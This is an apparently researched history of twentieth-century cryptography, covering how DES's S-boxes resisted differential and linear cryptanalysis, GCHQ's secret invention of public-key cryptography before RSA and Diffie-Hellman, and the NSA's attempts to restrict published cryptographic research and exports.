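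The attacker needs the target's own machine to encrypt a very large number of plaintext pairs with the right starting difference. This is a chosen-plaintext attack, which is much harder to arrange than eavesdropping. The attacker looks for pairs whose ciphertexts differ in the way the series predicts. For such a pair, the ciphertexts reveal the message bits that went into the last round, and the series predicts the difference that came out of each box there. With the difference 110100 going in and 0010 coming out, only 16 of the 64 possible inputs fit. XORing them with the known message bits leaves 16 candidates for six bits of the key. Other pairs give other lists, and pairs that matched by accident give misleading ones, but with enough pairs the true value appears more often than the rest.

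### How the S-boxes resist it

Coppersmith published eight rules, S-1 to S-8, that the S-boxes had to satisfy. Under S-7, no more than 8 of the 32 pairs with any given input difference may give the same output difference, so each active box multiplies the probability of the series by at most a quarter. The example of 110100 and 0010 is exactly at this limit.

Other rules force more boxes to become active. S-4 requires that two inputs differing in one bit give outputs that differ in at least two, and S-5 requires the same of inputs that differ in exactly the two middle bits. Suppose an attacker finds a series in which only one box is active in a certain round. Its neighbors are inactive, so the bits it shares with them can't differ, and only its two middle bits can. If one of them differs, S-4 applies, and if both do, S-5 applies, so at least two output bits differ. The shuffle sends these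 bits to different boxes. A round's output is the XOR of the halves used in the rounds before and after it, so each differing bit activates a box in one of those two rounds.

S-6 covers two neighboring active boxes. The attacker wants each box to give the same output for two different inputs, because the difference then spreads no further. S-3 already prevents this when only a box's four middle bits change. Both boxes could therefore do it only if the two input bits they share both differed, and the second box's input difference began with 11 and ended with 00. S-6 requires the outputs to differ for any such input difference.

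Coppersmith used these rules and similar ones for the shuffle to show that, with one exception, an average of at least 1.6 boxes must be active per round. That is about 26 active boxes over 16 rounds, and a quarter multiplied by itself 26 times is less than 1 in 10¹⁵.

The exception is a pattern with three neighboring active boxes in every second round and none in the rounds between. Each of the three boxes can return the same output for two different inputs, with probabilities of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32 in the attacker's best case. The product is 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. The IBM team knew about this pattern and could not eliminate it. Following rule S-8, they ordered the eight boxes to make the attacker's best case as unlikely as possible, which resulted in the 1 in 234 probability.

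### What Biham and Shamir found

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, began investigating differential cryptanalysis in 1988 without knowing any of this. Their attack on DES uses the same three-box pattern, but they found ways to do without it in the first and last few rounds, so it has to hold for only 12 of the 16. Six of those 12 rounds have active boxes, so the attack needs roughly 234⁶ chosen plaintexts, which is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, or slightly over 2⁴⁷. Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) that a simple check discards more than 99.9 percent of the ciphertexts as soon as they arrive, leaving about 2³⁶ to analyze in about 2³⁷ steps.

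The key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 500 times the number of plaintexts the attack needs. Before this attack, the best published shortcut against the full cipher had only halved the search. That shortcut works because flipping every bit of both the plaintext and the key in DES flips every bit of the ciphertext.

Coppersmith objected to comparing the 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts the attack needs with the 2⁵⁶ keys in an exhaustive search. An attacker can test keys on a private machine for as long as money allows, but only a machine that holds the secret key can encrypt the chosen plaintexts. At eight bytes each, the plaintexts come to more than a million gigabytes, and no bank would encrypt that much for a stranger under a single key. His objection is sound, and the attack, though important to theorists, did not threaten anyone who used DES.

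The attack was far more effective against altered versions of the cipher. Biham and Shamir broke DES with eight rounds instead of 16 in two minutes on a personal computer. They also found that almost any change to its structure made it much weaker. De Meyer and Vaudenay note that even putting the same eight substitution tables in a different order had this effect. These results support Coppersmith's account, because a team unaware of the attack would have been very unlikely to choose tables, and an order for them, that nearly any change would weaken.

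The same results are the best evidence against a trapdoor in the S-boxes. The non-random structure that worried the mathematicians in 1976 was, at least in large part, a defense against an attack they did not know. They were right that the structure was there, but they couldn't tell whether it was a defense or a trapdoor without knowing the designers' reasons. Nobody can rule out a trapdoor that researchers have missed for decades. However, the NSA also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which would have been reckless if the agency knew of a flaw that others might find.

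The lead lasted about sixteen years if it ended when the method was published in 1990, or fourteen if it ended when Biham and Shamir began their work in 1988. Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES in 1989 but did not reveal the method. Sean Murphy published it in 1990 in an attack on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. Shortly before their book went to press, Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir that IBM had known of the method, and they wrote that IBM had kept it secret for eighteen years. Coppersmith's own article followed in 1994. He said the IBM team had called the method the "T attack".

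### The attack that DES resisted less well

Mitsuru Matsui developed a second method, linear cryptanalysis, which was still unpublished when Coppersmith wrote his article. It uses sums of bits rather than differences between messages. The attacker XORs some of a box's input bits together, does the same with some of its output bits, and compares the two results. If the box were ideal, they would agree for half of the 64 possible inputs. If they agree noticeably more or less often, the attacker can treat the box as approximately linear and combine such approximations across rounds until they reveal something about the key.

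By Coppersmith's figures, the linear attack needs about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, a tenth of what the differential attack needs. The attacker also doesn't have to choose the text, so an eavesdropper who knows what some of the messages contained can use the attack. Coppersmith still considered it much harder to carry out than trying every key.

IBM's rules covered only part of this danger. S-2 required that no single output bit be close to a sum of input bits, but attackers can also use sums of several output bits. Coppersmith wrote that a rule against this would have strengthened the cipher but that, as far as he could remember, the team had none. De Meyer and Vaudenay set a limit under which no sum of several output bits could equal a sum of input bits for more than 46 of the 64 inputs or for fewer than 18. Only one of the eight standard boxes meets this limit.

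By 1974, IBM's designers had prepared thoroughly for one powerful attack but only partly for another, which outsiders discovered about two decades later. The NSA may not have known about the second attack either, or it may have known and said nothing because the cipher was already strong enough for its purposes. The cipher's tables would look the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

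### The length of the key

The critics also complained that someone could find a key by trying every possible one, which required no secret mathematics. Diffie and Hellman described a machine with a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond, that would try all the keys in about a day. They estimated that the machine would cost $20 million, or about $5,000 for each key it found. The bureau replied that its existing computers would need 17,000 years. Most participants at a workshop in August 1976 thought that a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build and then need between six months and ten years for a full search. One scientist predicted that by 1990, $72 million would buy a machine that could finish the search in a day.

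The bureau promised to review the standard every five years. Critics answered that some data would remain sensitive for longer than that, and that a cipher would be hard to replace once everyone used it. Tuchman and the bureau already knew of a remedy, which was to apply DES three times with different keys for an effective key length of 112 or 168 bits. According to NIST, the bureau did not stress this in its public reply.

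The overwhelming majority of scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years, and as far as anyone outside the agencies knows, it was. But it remained a federal standard for more than twenty. In 1997 a large network of computers found a DES key in about five months. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine found one in about four and a half days. In the preface to its book on the machine, EFF (1998) complained that the government was recommending a method that did not keep information private, even though it knew fairly simple ways to break it.

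These figures make the NSA's original request for a 48-bit key look worse. A 48-bit key has 1/256 as many possible values as a 56-bit one, so the foundation's machine would have found it in about 25 minutes. The machine would have needed a little over three years to find a key of the 64 bits IBM started with. At Diffie and Hellman's prices, a machine that could search all 48-bit keys in a day would have cost about $80,000 in the 1970s. Plenty of companies could have paid that, and so could the Soviet Union, whose eavesdropping was the agency's reason for supporting a strong standard.

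The critics were therefore wrong about the S-boxes, which the NSA helped to strengthen, but right about the key, which it tried to shorten. Both efforts fit its aim of a cipher that only a very expensive search could break. The NSA expected to be among the few organizations that could afford the search, but that advantage was bound to shrink as chips became cheaper.

### Who held the lead

IBM and the NSA both understood differential cryptanalysis by the mid-1970s, but their accounts don't establish which discovered it first. Tuchman's remark about a requirement he had not known suggests that the agency taught IBM something. IBM similarly told critics that it could not share all its design rules because the NSA's tests of the cipher had produced sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss. Coppersmith, however, describes his team as already knowing the attack and talking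 with the NSA about whether to reveal it. IBM may have found the basic attack and the NSA a stronger form of it, but that is a guess. None of the accounts dates the agency's discovery, so its lead over outside researchers may have been longer than sixteen years.

IBM's part in this weakens the idea that only a state could have had such knowledge. Coppersmith names ten developers, who worked with several consultants. IBM was one of the few companies trying to design a good cipher. The team had a commercial reason to do so and, unlike the wartime codebreakers, did not need a supply of enemy messages. They either matched the NSA's knowledge of this technique or came close enough to apply it as soon as the agency gave them a requirement.

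The NSA also depended on IBM to stay silent. Coppersmith explains that publishing the design rules would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. He doesn't name any cipher that the agency broke with it, so outsiders can't judge how much the secrecy helped.

Some of the harm is easier to see, because other designers published ciphers during those years without knowing about the attack. FEAL's designers at NTT described it as better than DES in several respects. The Dutch cryptographer Bert den Boer broke its first, four-round version with between 100 and 10,000 chosen plaintexts. NTT doubled the number of rounds, and other researchers broke that version with 10,000. Biham and Shamir also used their method against versions of Khafre and LOKI, two newer ciphers, and of Snefru, a hash function that Ralph Merkle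 designed for Xerox. Anyone who trusted these systems in the 1980s was exposed to any government that already had the technique.

Secrecy also kept the NSA from defending its good work on the S-boxes, because explaining their structure would have revealed the attack. Johnson admits that the Senate committee's assurance did little to calm the academics. Two outsiders eventually settled the question by attacking the cipher and publishing their results.

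They could do so because the bureau had published DES in full. A generation of researchers learned cryptanalysis by attacking it, and much of the open literature of the 1970s and 1980s was about it. The NSA had helped produce a sound public cipher, which gave outsiders a good example of the agency's standards to study. NIST later chose the successor to DES in an open contest, which drew little of the suspicion of trapdoors that had followed DES.

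## Public-key cryptography, discovered first at GCHQ

DES users had to be given a shared secret key before they could send anything. In the 1960s, delivering keys was mainly a problem for the armed forces. Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, recalls that the need for secure communications was growing rapidly, that managing keys took a great deal of labor, and that larger networks raised worries about security. According to Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, the cost of delivering keys led James Ellis to look for an alternative. Ellis worked on the protective side of GCHQ, in the Communications-Electronics Security Group, which supplied ciphers to the British government and armed forces.

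### Ellis's argument that no shared secret is needed

Ellis at first assumed, like everyone else, that the problem had no solution. If the recipient knew nothing that an interceptor didn't, the interceptor could read whatever the recipient could. He changed his mind after finding a Bell Telephone report from October 1944 about secure speech. In the scheme it described, the recipient of a call puts loud noise on the line while the caller talks. An eavesdropper hears the noise, but the recipient knows what the noise was and can subtract it. The recipient never has to share this secret with the caller, because the recipient helps to disguise the message.

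In bed one night, Ellis asked himself whether an ordinary cipher could work in the same way, and he proved in a few minutes that it could. His January 1970 paper, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, sets out the proof with three enormous lookup tables, which the interceptor may also have. Suppose the recipient picks the secret number 6, finds that the first table turns 6 into 2, and sends 2 to the sender. The sender looks up message 9 in column 2 of the second table, finds 4, and sends 4 back. The third table reverses the second for anyone who knows the secret number, so the recipient looks up 4 and 6 together and finds 9.

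The interceptor has seen only 2 and 4. Since the entries are in random order, the interceptor has to search the first table for the 2 or column 2 of the second table for the 4. That is easy with ten entries, but for a message of 100 bits, or about 20 letters, the column has 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

Nobody could build tables of that size either, and Ellis called his result only an "existence theorem". It showed that the requirements did not contradict one another, so some mathematical rule might replace the tables. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the idea to a padlock that anyone can snap shut but only its owner can open. Ellis reported that he had tried and failed to find a suitable rule, though some attempts had seemed close. He said his number theory was weak, and he left the search to others.

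### Cocks's method and RSA

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after giving up a doctorate in number theory at Oxford, and solved Ellis's problem within six weeks. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, his mentor Nick Patterson described the problem to him one afternoon, and Cocks worked out the basis of an answer at home that night. He thought it helped that he didn't know how many people had already failed to solve it.

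In the method that Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, proposed, the recipient picks two prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends their product *n* to the sender. Neither prime may divide the other minus one. The sender raises the message to the power *n*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder, which mathematicians write with "mod". If the primes are 3 and 11, *n* is 33, and the message 4 becomes

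4³³ mod 33 = 31

To decrypt it, the recipient needs a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 10, which is 11 − 1. That number is 7, because 3 × 7 is 21. The recipient also needs a number that leaves 1 when multiplied by 11 and divided by 2, which is 3 − 1. Here 7 works again, since 77 is odd, so a single calculation recovers the message:

31⁷ mod 33 = 4

With larger primes the two exponents usually differ, and the recipient does one calculation for each prime and combines the results.

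The method works because the remainders of successive powers repeat, every ten steps when the divisor is 11 and every two steps when it is 3. Between them, the sender and recipient raise 4 to the power 33 × 7, or 231, which is one more than a multiple of both ten and two. The result therefore leaves the same remainders as 4 itself when divided by 11 or 3.

The recipient found the exponent 7 from the numbers 10 and 2, which come from the separate primes. An interceptor who sees only 33 has neither number, but anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can find the 7 in the same way and read every message sent with that *n*. Cocks estimated that the users' work would grow roughly as the square or cube of the number of digits in *n*, while factoring took about *n*^¼ steps, or about 10²⁵ for a 100-digit *n*. Doubling the number of digits multiplies the users' work by at most about eight but raises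 the interceptor's to 10⁵⁰ steps. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to factor, so users need longer numbers than these figures suggest.

An interceptor can also guess a message, encrypt the guess and compare the result with the intercepted ciphertext. With *n* = 33, there are few enough possible messages to try them all. Ellis had foreseen this in 1970 and recommended padding predictable messages with random material.

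Unlike Cocks's version, RSA lets the recipient choose the sender's exponent. With the same two primes, the recipient could choose 3. The sender would then calculate 4³ = 64 and again get a remainder of 31, with much less work. Ellis described Cocks's version as a special case of RSA and called the differences superficial.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, the inventors of RSA, also saw that the private exponent could produce digital signatures, which they mentioned in the title of their memo. In the example, the exponent's holder signs the number 4 by calculating 4⁷ mod 33, which is 16, and anyone can check that 16³³ mod 33 is 4. Cocks's method could therefore have made signatures, but as Schneier pointed out, GCHQ did not think of them.

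### Williamson's key exchange

Two months after Cocks's note, his colleague and childhood friend Malcolm Williamson found a different method. It resembles sending a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and sends it, the recipient adds a second lock and returns it, the sender removes the first lock and sends it again, and the recipient removes the second lock and opens it. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) replaces the locks with secret powers. Each person raises the message to a secret power, and the two powers can be undone in either order. The disadvantage is that the two people must transmit three bits for every bit of the message.

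Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, described a simpler scheme, now known as Diffie-Hellman key exchange. It doesn't send a message at all. It gives two people the same secret number, which they then use as the key for an ordinary cipher. They first agree, in the open, on a base and a prime, for example 3 and 17. One person secretly picks 6 and the other secretly picks 7:

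- The first sends 3⁶ mod 17 = 15.
- The second sends 3⁷ mod 17 = 11.
- The first calculates 11⁶ mod 17 = 8.
- The second calculates 15⁷ mod 17 = 8.

Both have calculated 3⁴² mod 17, because raising 3 to the power 6 and then 7 gives the same result as doing it in the opposite order. An eavesdropper has 3, 17, 15 and 11. Multiplying 15 by 11 gives 3¹³ mod 17, which doesn't reveal 3⁴² mod 17. The obvious attack is to work out which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 17, a problem called the discrete logarithm. This takes a few seconds with 17, but nobody has published a practical method for a well-chosen, sufficiently large prime.

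### How long the leads were

| Step | GCHQ report | Open counterpart | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages need no shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman's conference paper, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A method based on factoring | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's memo, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography*, November 1976 | 3 months |

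The last lead is the least certain. An NSA official described Diffie and Hellman's method in a memo of 15 October, so Diffie and Hellman had written it down before the journal appeared, and possibly before Williamson wrote his note. But Williamson's 1974 scheme relied on the same hard problem, and the lead is two years and ten months if measured from his report on that scheme.

GCHQ's first lead, of six years, was its longest, but for nearly four of those years the agency knew only that a solution might exist and had no method. None of these discoveries needed intercepted traffic or large computers, which had been so important in wartime codebreaking. Ellis had customers with a costly problem, and Cocks had the right training. Hellman (2002), in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography*, recalled colleagues telling him he was crazy to work in a field where the NSA had had a huge budget for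 decades, but the budget mattered less on this subject than they supposed.

### Why GCHQ did not use it

GCHQ considered how to build Cocks's system but decided it would cost too much. Cocks told Chalkdust that this was correct at the time. Computers of the 1970s could not run the system at a useful speed, so the agency would have needed special hardware, which would still have been very slow. The idea was meant to save money.

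Williamson's own estimate was less discouraging, though it involved a good deal of guesswork. He thought a minicomputer could produce 1,600 bits of shared key in about five minutes. That is far too slow for encrypting a stream of messages, but it is enough for 28 DES keys and faster than sending them by courier. In 1970 Ellis had called this use, "remote key setting", very profitable. GCHQ's objection must therefore have been mainly to the price of the equipment, for which the released papers give no figures.

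Williamson also explained that he had written up his method late partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for public-key cryptography. He had no proof that breaking the method was hard, and this worried him even though he admitted that the same was true of ordinary ciphers. He hoped that someone who knew more number theory would choose suitable values, and regretted that he lacked the background to understand a recent paper on the difficulty of computations. Campbell observes in *Going to war over prime numbers* (1999) that an academic in his position could have asked the best people anywhere in the world.

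The NSA was still unconvinced by public-key cryptography (PKC) in 1981. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a lecture for newcomers to the agency, listed the drawbacks. A key would have to be about 1,000 bits long, even for a short message, and a single transmission error would make the whole message unintelligible. Anyone who lost a private key would expose every message previously received with it. Worst, an impostor could send a target the impostor's own public key and pose as anyone. Boak concluded that the NSA was "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future", though it might be useful for resupplying ordinary keys to small groups.

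The impostor problem is serious, but outsiders had published a remedy by 1978. A trusted body signs a certificate stating who owns a public key. This remedy depends on digital signatures, the application that GCHQ had missed.

### What the NSA knew

GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with its intelligence allies, so the NSA had it before the public did. In July 1976 Ellis wrote a classified paper on Diffie and Hellman's conference talk. Bomgardner reports in *Non-Secret Encryption* that Ellis thought the two Americans had little idea how to make their proposal work, but they soon proved him wrong. Andrew Arenth of the NSA's communications security organization assessed the damage in the October memo, titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, warned in the agency's technical journal that the NSA's technical advantage "will certainly be eroded" as outsiders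 learned more.

Some NSA officials have claimed that their agency discovered public-key cryptography even earlier. Bobby Inman said while he was the NSA's director that it had the technique a decade before Diffie and Hellman, but he offered no evidence. Bellovin recounts in *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography* that in 1993 Jim Frazer, a retired senior NSA official, traced the invention to a memorandum about locks for nuclear weapons in NATO, which President Kennedy signed in June 1962. Bellovin suspects that the government wanted an undeniable record of who had ordered a weapon's use, which a digital signature would provide. But ordinary cryptography could have controlled the locks, and parts of the supporting memo are redacted.

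Arenth's assessment is better evidence, because he wrote it for colleagues at the time. He traced the discrete logarithm method to Williamson, not to anyone at the NSA. He may not have known about every secret project, but until the agency releases a dated paper from the 1960s, the more likely account is that the NSA learned the idea from GCHQ.

### The disclosure in 1997

Diffie heard Inman's remarks in the early 1980s and began looking for the source. In 1982 he persuaded Ellis to meet him at a pub in Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based, and suddenly asked how Ellis had come to invent non-secret encryption. According to Bomgardner, Ellis answered that Diffie had invented it, and asked who had said otherwise.

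GCHQ kept up the denial for another fifteen years. It relented because Cocks was due to present new public-key research at Cirencester in 1997 and expected people to ask whether he had worked on early versions. Ellis, who had written his history of the subject a decade earlier, died on 25 November 1997, shortly before its release. Schneier dates the release to 1 December, and Blaze (1997) recommended the paper to a cryptographers' mailing list on 16 December, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*.

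Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained that GCHQ had put the papers on the web without letting historians see the originals, so nobody could rule out later improvements. GCHQ partly met her complaint in 2016, when Hannigan released facsimiles of two of Ellis's papers. Arenth's memo also supports GCHQ's account, since it places Williamson's 1974 paper in another agency's files two decades before the disclosure. Diffie accepted the British claim. Secondhand accounts still confuse who discovered what. An NSA page honoring the three men, for example, credits Ellis with the factoring method.

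### Who had a use for it

The best evidence that secrecy wasted the discovery comes from the US nuclear weapons program. In 1993 Bellovin heard Gus Simmons, who worked on the command and control of nuclear weapons, say that he had learned about public-key cryptography from a column in *Scientific American*. Simmons said he saw at once what it meant for his field and rewrote the talk he was flying to Australia to give. He might have known already and been unable to say so, but Bellovin did not get that impression. Campbell tells a similar story about an unnamed American, perhaps Simmons, who designed equipment for checking arms control treaties. By 1986 RSA was running in sealed American boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Cocks also learned about RSA from *Scientific American*, over lunch.

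Ellis saw from the start that public-key cryptography would be valuable for delivering keys, so Campbell's conclusion that GCHQ never understood what it had is unfair to him. But the agency evaluated the idea only for that purpose, found it too expensive and stopped. The people who found other uses for it did so after reading about it in published work.

GCHQ's defenders can answer that its job was to protect British government communications and it had no duty to found an industry. In 1973 hardly anyone outside government used cryptography, and Cocks says he did not foresee the internet. Publication would also have helped hostile states. Ellis argued that cryptography, unlike other sciences, is most valuable when adversaries know least about it.

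The answer is reasonable for the years before 1977, but if GCHQ's computers were too slow for the method, the Soviet Union would probably have struggled with it as well, so secrecy denied an adversary little. After Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published, despite attempts to stop American researchers from presenting such work, the mathematics was public, yet GCHQ stayed silent for another twenty years. According to LinuxSecurity's summary of an interview with Cocks and Ralph Benjamin, the agency's former chief scientist, one motive was to hide how closely GCHQ worked with the NSA.

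Hannigan admitted in 2016 that GCHQ had not been "instinctively keen to share with academia". Cocks changed some of that after becoming its chief mathematician. He had found that staff lacked time to keep up with outside research, so he sponsored university posts and later set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, where academics spend half their time on problems GCHQ chooses.

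## The NSA's attempts to control published cryptography, 1975 to 2000

GCHQ stayed silent after outsiders rediscovered public-key cryptography. Most of those outsiders were in the United States, and the NSA "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public", in Johnson's words. Its efforts to control research papers mostly failed. Export limits on companies' products worked much better, and they weakened security inside the United States as well as abroad.

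### The Meyer letter

American law classed cryptographic devices as munitions, so exporting them required a license under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The rules also covered technical data, which, as Kahn explains, meant any unclassified information that could help someone design or operate a listed item. Disclosing such data to a foreigner counted as export, even at a meeting inside the United States. Read literally, the rules made it illegal to give a talk on ciphers without government approval if the audience included even one foreign student.

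In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that its cryptography articles and talks might violate the arms regulations. The IEEE had published Diffie and Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer gave only his home address, but *Science* soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted that he had acted alone. Johnson agrees, but adds that Meyer had been promoting the same idea inside the agency, which was considering it along with several others.

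Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in an account for Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that Schwartz thought publication was legal but warned that the university could not go to jail for Hellman if a court disagreed. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. At Cornell he presented the papers of two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, who stood beside him on the stage, because Schwartz had reasoned that a long court case would hurt a new graduate more than a tenured professor.

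MIT stopped mailing out the RSA paper for a time, then resumed, and the government prosecuted nobody. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, a Justice Department memorandum later concluded that the regulations were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing their own ideas about cryptography.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

A 1951 law required the Patent Office to impose a secrecy order on a patent application if a defense agency asked for one. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device designed by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. Six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a letter saying that he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The letter gave no reason for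 the order, no end date and no way to appeal (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for the "phaserphone", a voice scrambler they hoped to sell for about $100 to telephone and citizens' band radio users. Both cases drew protests and press coverage. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

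The NSA's director defended the Davida order by saying that a patent application implied a profit motive, and that there would have been no order if Davida had published in a journal. Kahn pointed out that this avoided the question of whether the invention endangered the agency's work. If it did, a journal article would have done the same damage.

Adi Shamir and two Israeli colleagues had applied for a US patent on a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office ordered them to keep the method secret and report every foreigner who had learned of it. They were foreigners themselves and had spent the previous summer lecturing about it in Israel, Europe and the United States. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* recounts that American scientists and a *New York Times* reporter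 called the NSA, and that the order was lifted within two days. Landau could say only that the NSA appeared to have helped, but Johnson's history confirms that it did.

### Research grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for much of the academic work on cryptography. In 1975 one of its grantees asked whether only the NSA had the right to fund such work, and the foundation's lawyers found no basis for that claim. Two NSA officials visited the foundation in the spring of 1977 to ask for more coordination. The foundation agreed to send the NSA proposals for comment, but said it would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding.

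Reviewing grant proposals was a poor way for the NSA to stop discoveries, because reviewers had to predict what researchers would discover. The NSA approved the proposal from Ron Rivest that led to RSA. Corrigan-Gibbs quotes an internal NSA history that describes the proposal's wording as "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

The agency was more alert in 1980. It advised that publishing work proposed by Rivest and by Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, could seriously harm national security. The NSF told Adleman that it could not pay for part of his project. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then called to offer him NSA funding, but Adleman feared that the agency would classify the results. After the dispute reached the front page of the *New York Times*, the NSF funded him itself, but required him to submit any results that might need classification and wait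 up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to this clause and negotiated different wording for Rivest, whose grant arrived nine months after Adleman's.

The NSA also set up its own program of unclassified grants, and Hellman was among the first applicants. Funding agencies rarely have to explain a refusal, so outsiders can't tell how many projects the NSA's advice stopped. By 1988, however, Landau found that researchers' fears of losing civilian funding had not come true.

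### Inman's case for limits

Inman had become director in July 1977, at almost the same time as Meyer posted his letter. A committee of senior NSA officials gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law or persuade researchers to cooperate. G Group, one of the agency's codebreaking divisions, wanted to do nothing, because any public argument would alert other countries to the weakness of their ciphers and encourage them to buy better ones.

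Inman first tried legislation. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the circulation of sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with up to five years in prison for violators. Congress and the Carter administration were trying to reduce the Pentagon's control over commerce at the time, and the bill did not pass.

Inman had more success in person. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf" with hostile professors. Then the university's vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked them to suppose that Inman was telling the truth and to say how they would solve the problem, and they began to discuss compromises. In January 1979 Inman gave what Johnson describes as the first public speech by an NSA director. In a statement from that year, reproduced by MIT CSAIL, he warned that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters"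 would seriously damage the government's ability to collect signals intelligence and protect its own secrets.

He could not give examples without alerting the countries concerned, so in the speech he said only that the NSA would not still be in the business if it didn't have some successes.

### How the voluntary review worked

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered compulsory review of every cryptography paper but rejected it, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed without security clearances.

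In early 1981 the group, with Hellman voting in favor, recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would return each manuscript promptly with any requests for changes, deletions or delay, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The committee's findings would bind neither side, and authors and publishers could ignore the procedure.

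Davida cast the only vote against the plan. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary arrangement could lead to a compulsory one. He thought the NSA should protect its position by staying ahead of other researchers. An NSF advisory panel also attacked the plan in July 1981 as "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to damage American research.

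About 46 papers had gone through the process when Wallerstein wrote in 1982. The NSA had raised concerns about two of them and resolved both cases with the authors. By January 1988 the total was over 500. The agency would no longer give exact figures, but told Landau it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher did not publish a piece of work because of an NSA request.

These numbers don't support the critics' fear of widespread suppression, though some computer scientists told Landau that even voluntary submission discouraged research. They are also weak evidence that the review protected any secrets. Authors who expected an objection could choose not to submit, and the Association for Computing Machinery, which encouraged its members to take part, did not check whether they had. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might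 get out because journals received manuscripts at the same time as the agency. Hellman thought the problem started earlier, since researchers talk about their results long before they submit them.

Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also used and understood the technology, and few papers caused it difficulty. The field did not stay that small. Inman recalled that the review "fell apart" after about a decade because cryptography had acquired so many uses.

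### The 40-bit limit

The government still controlled what companies could sell abroad. A product on the munitions list needed a separate license for each customer. Approval took weeks or months, and a software company that sold through dealers often didn't know who its customers were. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reported that the NSA had used the rules to block nearly all exports of products containing cryptography, even antivirus software.

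A 1992 agreement made a narrow exception. According to Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption*, the State Department would approve mass-market programs that used the cipher RC2 or RC4 with short keys. Keys could be at most 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible values, 1/65,536 as many as a DES key. A personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. A machine as fast as the one the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998 would find the key in about six seconds on average.

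Even this was a concession by the NSA. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that an interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If most traffic carried even weak encryption, the system could no longer select messages by their content, and its storage would fill up.

Diffie and Landau argue that the limit also had much of its effect inside the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Building a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, and the two had to work together. Foreign customers could also tell from the strong version that they were getting something worse. Many companies therefore sold the weak version to everybody. The export rules thus limited the encryption that Americans could easily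 buy, even though no law restricted what they could use.

In 1993 the government looked for a more lasting solution with the Clipper chip, which had a longer key and built-in government access, but few people wanted it. The National Research Council's *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996) recommended relaxing export controls progressively without abolishing them.

### Source code as speech

In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, a cipher he had built from a hash function. He had described it in a paper and in source code, and he later added English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The department ruled that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license for all three. It exempted the paper only in June 1995, after he sued.

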